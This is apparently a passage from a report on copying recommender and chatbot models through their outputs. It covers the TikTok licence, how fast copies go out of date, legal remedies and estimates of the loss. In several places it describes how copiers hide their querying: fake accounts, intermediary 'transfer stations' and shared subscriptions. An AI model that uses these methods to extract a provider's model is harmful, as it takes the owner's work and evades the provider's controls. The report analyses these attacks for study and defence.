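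ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture, but neither side has published the licence. In a May letter, Senator Markey (2026) asked the venture's head whether ByteDance had handed over the source code once or would keep supervising it, which parts the licence covered, and whether the retraining would include the whole recommendation system. In July, the Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that the American version no longer counted as ByteDance's software, partly because the venture was retraining the algorithm. The department relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel, so its opinion doesn't independently confirm how much retraining had taken place.

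The reported prices come from earlier negotiations. Bloomberg's *ByteDance to Get About 50% of TikTok US Profit Under Trump Deal* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that ByteDance would get a licence fee and a share of profits, together worth about half of the US profit. A report carried by NDTV that September put the proposed fee at 20% of incremental revenue, or revenue above some starting level. It also gave a sale price of about $14 billion, compared with the $35 billion to $40 billion analysts had expected, and suggested that the profit-sharing might explain the gap.

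If the fee was 20% and incremental revenue was, say, $5 billion a year, ByteDance would receive $1 billion a year. An owner could lose such income if a potential licensee copied the model instead of licensing it. But the gap of $21 billion to $26 billion isn't the price of the algorithm, because ByteDance also kept revenue-producing businesses and political pressure affected the sale.

A licensee also gets much more than an attacker could copy. Markey cites a Justice Department official's estimate that TikTok's various algorithms contain two billion lines of code, including systems that moderate content. A surrogate trained on recommendation lists would contain none of that code. The venture planned to retrain the algorithm to guard against Chinese manipulation, so the plan is little evidence that even the real algorithm needs fresh local data to perform well.

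### How quickly a copy goes out of date

A copy is a snapshot of a model that the owner keeps improving. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a Spotify study, provides the clearest evidence of how fast such a snapshot goes out of date. The researchers trained a sequential recommender on music and podcast streams from 2015 to the end of 2021, covering about 10,000 users and about 10 million tracks and podcasts. They then left the model unchanged and tested how well it predicted later choices.

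The table gives each score as a percentage of the model's initial score. The hit rate is the same as Recall@10, and NDCG@10 gives more credit for higher places:

| Test period | NDCG@10 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| One month | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| One year | 88.2% | 90.3% |
| Three years | 69.1% | 63.0% |

Much of the first year's decline occurred within a month, but the model was still useful after a year. The later figures may be too high, because the paper describes similar tests as covering the whole period up to each date. If these tests did too, the one-year score of 88.2% averages the good early weeks with worse later ones, and the model would have scored lower at the end of the year.

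These models were all originals, and a copy would start with a lower score. The 2021 surrogates averaged about 94.5% of their targets' Recall@10. A copy that started at that level and aged like the Spotify model would have about 85% of the target's original score after a year (0.945 × 0.903). This estimate is rough because the two studies used different data and tests.

The owner can repair most of this damage with data its users supply anyway. In the Spotify study, continuing to train a year-old model on a random 20% of the new data recovered 38% of the accuracy that retraining on all of it would recover. A carefully chosen subset recovered 72%. An attacker with no users would have to collect more lists from the platform, though this result suggests that an update might need far fewer than the original copy did.

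Yandex measured the effect of an outdated model separately from the effect of outdated user information. Its system uses a large model to compress each person's history into a stored vector, which a smaller model combines with the latest clicks. The improvement in click predictions fell by 0.38 percentage points when the stored vectors were five days old, and by 3.40 points when the large model was six months old. Ovchinnikov and colleagues report total improvements of 11.7 to 15.0 points for versions of this system, so the old model lost roughly a quarter of its benefit. A rival who kept feeding new clicks into an old copy would have the same problem.

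A recommender probably goes out of date faster for short videos than for music. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that sends newly trained user and item vectors to the live model every few minutes, because a person's interests can change that quickly. The system also deletes vectors for items that have been inactive for a set time, such as out-of-date videos. But the engineers found they could tolerate losing a day's updates when one of the servers holding the model failed. Since the other servers kept their updates, this finding doesn't show how well a complete day-old copy would perform.

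### A running start

Ageing matters less to a rival who only needs the copy for a few months. A new film service has no viewing records, so its first recommendations will be poor, and some early customers may leave before it can learn from them. A copied model would give those customers better recommendations. Their clicks would then help train the service's own model, which could replace the copy before it became badly out of date. The owner's loss could then last for years, because the customers the rival gained early would keep supplying it with data.

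Copying a model also doesn't give the copier the owner's long record of each user. A large Yandex model improved click predictions by 16.2 points when given up to 8,000 events from each person's history, while a version limited to the latest 200 events improved them by 7.3 points. The gain was 18.2 points for registered users, who averaged about 1,200 events, and 13.3 points for people known only by their device, who averaged about 550. Registered users may be more predictable for other reasons too, but the comparison of history lengths also suggests that longer records help.

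A new service would therefore gain less from even a perfect copy, because it would have little data about each customer to give the model. An established competitor has long customer histories, but it can also use them to train a good model of its own, so a copy adds less. The rival with the most to gain may be a company with many users and long records in a related business, such as a shop that is starting to sell films. It could know a lot about its customers but still lack the data to predict which films they would like.

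### Contracts and trade secrets

A lawsuit could recover some of the owner's loss, and the prospect of one raises the attacker's expected cost. Where the provider's terms forbid copying, the most obvious claim is breach of contract, but those terms bind only people who agreed to them. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of intermediaries, called transfer stations, that hide who is sending the requests, so the company that trains the copy may never have opened an account. Someone who browses a shop without logging in may not have accepted any terms either, and a court may doubt that a notice at the bottom of a page created a contract.

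The owner can bring a trade secret claim without a contract. Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A recommender's parameters and training data could easily qualify. The owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully, usually by "improper means". These include misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but the statute expressly allows reverse engineering.

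The attacker can argue that querying is reverse engineering, since the platform gives its answers to anyone who asks. The owner's best reply is that opening thousands of accounts under false names to get those answers looks like misrepresentation, unlike a shopper's ordinary browsing of a public website.

An American case about insurance prices supports part of the owner's argument. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect millions of quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up each quote. A million recommendation lists resemble those quotes in some ways, but a court could treat a surrogate differently because it learns to imitate how a model responds, whereas the competitor took stored data.

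Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets. It suggests charges of unauthorised access under the US computer fraud law might fit better where copiers used fraudulent credentials. Such charges would help a chatbot company more than a shop whose pages are open to everyone.

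Companies have nevertheless been turning to trade secret suits, which attorneys interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute partly to the lack of other protection for AI. These suits often concern people who change jobs. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed one that Elon Musk's xAI had brought against OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge found xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees. The case didn't involve queries, but it shows that a plaintiff needs evidence of what the defendant took and knew. Someone who copied a recommender slowly from ordinary accounts would leave little such evidence.

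### Copyright and government action

Copyright looks like a weaker basis for a claim. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that training on a chatbot's answers probably doesn't infringe copyright under traditional rules. An American court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, so answers written entirely by a model may have no protection. Copyright also doesn't cover ideas or methods of operation, so a court in *Lotus v. Borland* refused to protect the menu structure of a spreadsheet program.

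The argument is at least as strong for recommenders. A top-ten list contains the titles of other people's films, ranked by a program. The owner can claim copyright in the recommender's source code, but the attacker never sees that code.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its rival Westlaw, and rejected its fair use defence. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. The ruling may not help the owner of a copied model much, because Westlaw's editors wrote the summaries, whereas a model generates its own outputs.

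Even a good claim is worth little if the owner can't enforce a judgment. Just Security argues that Chinese AI companies face almost no expected cost for copying, which would make p × L close to zero, and that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce. It recommends first restricting exports to the companies involved, then imposing sanctions if they don't stop. Export restrictions have limits too, since some Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier restrictions. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies urged Congress to make intentional distillation a crime when it violates a provider's terms.

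These proposals concern national security and leading AI models. If a competitor in the same country copied a film service's recommender, the service would have to rely on an ordinary lawsuit, but it could at least collect damages if it won.

### Estimates of the loss

To win substantial damages, the owner would usually need to quantify the harm or the copier's gain. No one appears to have published a measurement of what a company lost because someone copied its recommender. The laboratory studies measured agreement, accuracy and the success of planned attacks, but they could not measure lost business because their target models had no customers.

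Estimates for chatbots exist, but they measure other things:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wildeford, using data from the research group Epoch AI | $18 billion | What OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on computing for research and development since 2024 |
| zeetwii, in *So you want to steal a model?*, a blog post | $3.2 million | The most that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have cost in fees |

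The owners need to recover the $18 billion they spent. A copier saves less than that, because the money paid for many models and for failed experiments, and a copier still needs its own computers and engineers.

The $3.2 million estimate assumes 8,000 tokens per exchange at $25 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's most expensive model at the time. On the same assumptions, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would have cost about $30 million. The copiers probably paid less, since the three US agencies say they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Their payments were income for the provider, although it had to pay for the computing.

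The agencies write that distillation gave Chinese companies much shorter development times and lower training costs, but the advisory's summary gives no dollar figure for either. According to a White House memo described in ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, copiers can release products that seem to perform comparably on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, which undermines the American market. A copy could therefore take customers from a better original if buyers judged it by those tests.

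Measuring those lost sales would require estimating what customers would have bought if the rival had trained its model without the copied answers. Some would have chosen the rival anyway because it was cheaper, and others would have bought nothing. The estimate would also depend on how much the answers improved the rival's model, which Just Security acknowledges is difficult to measure from outside.
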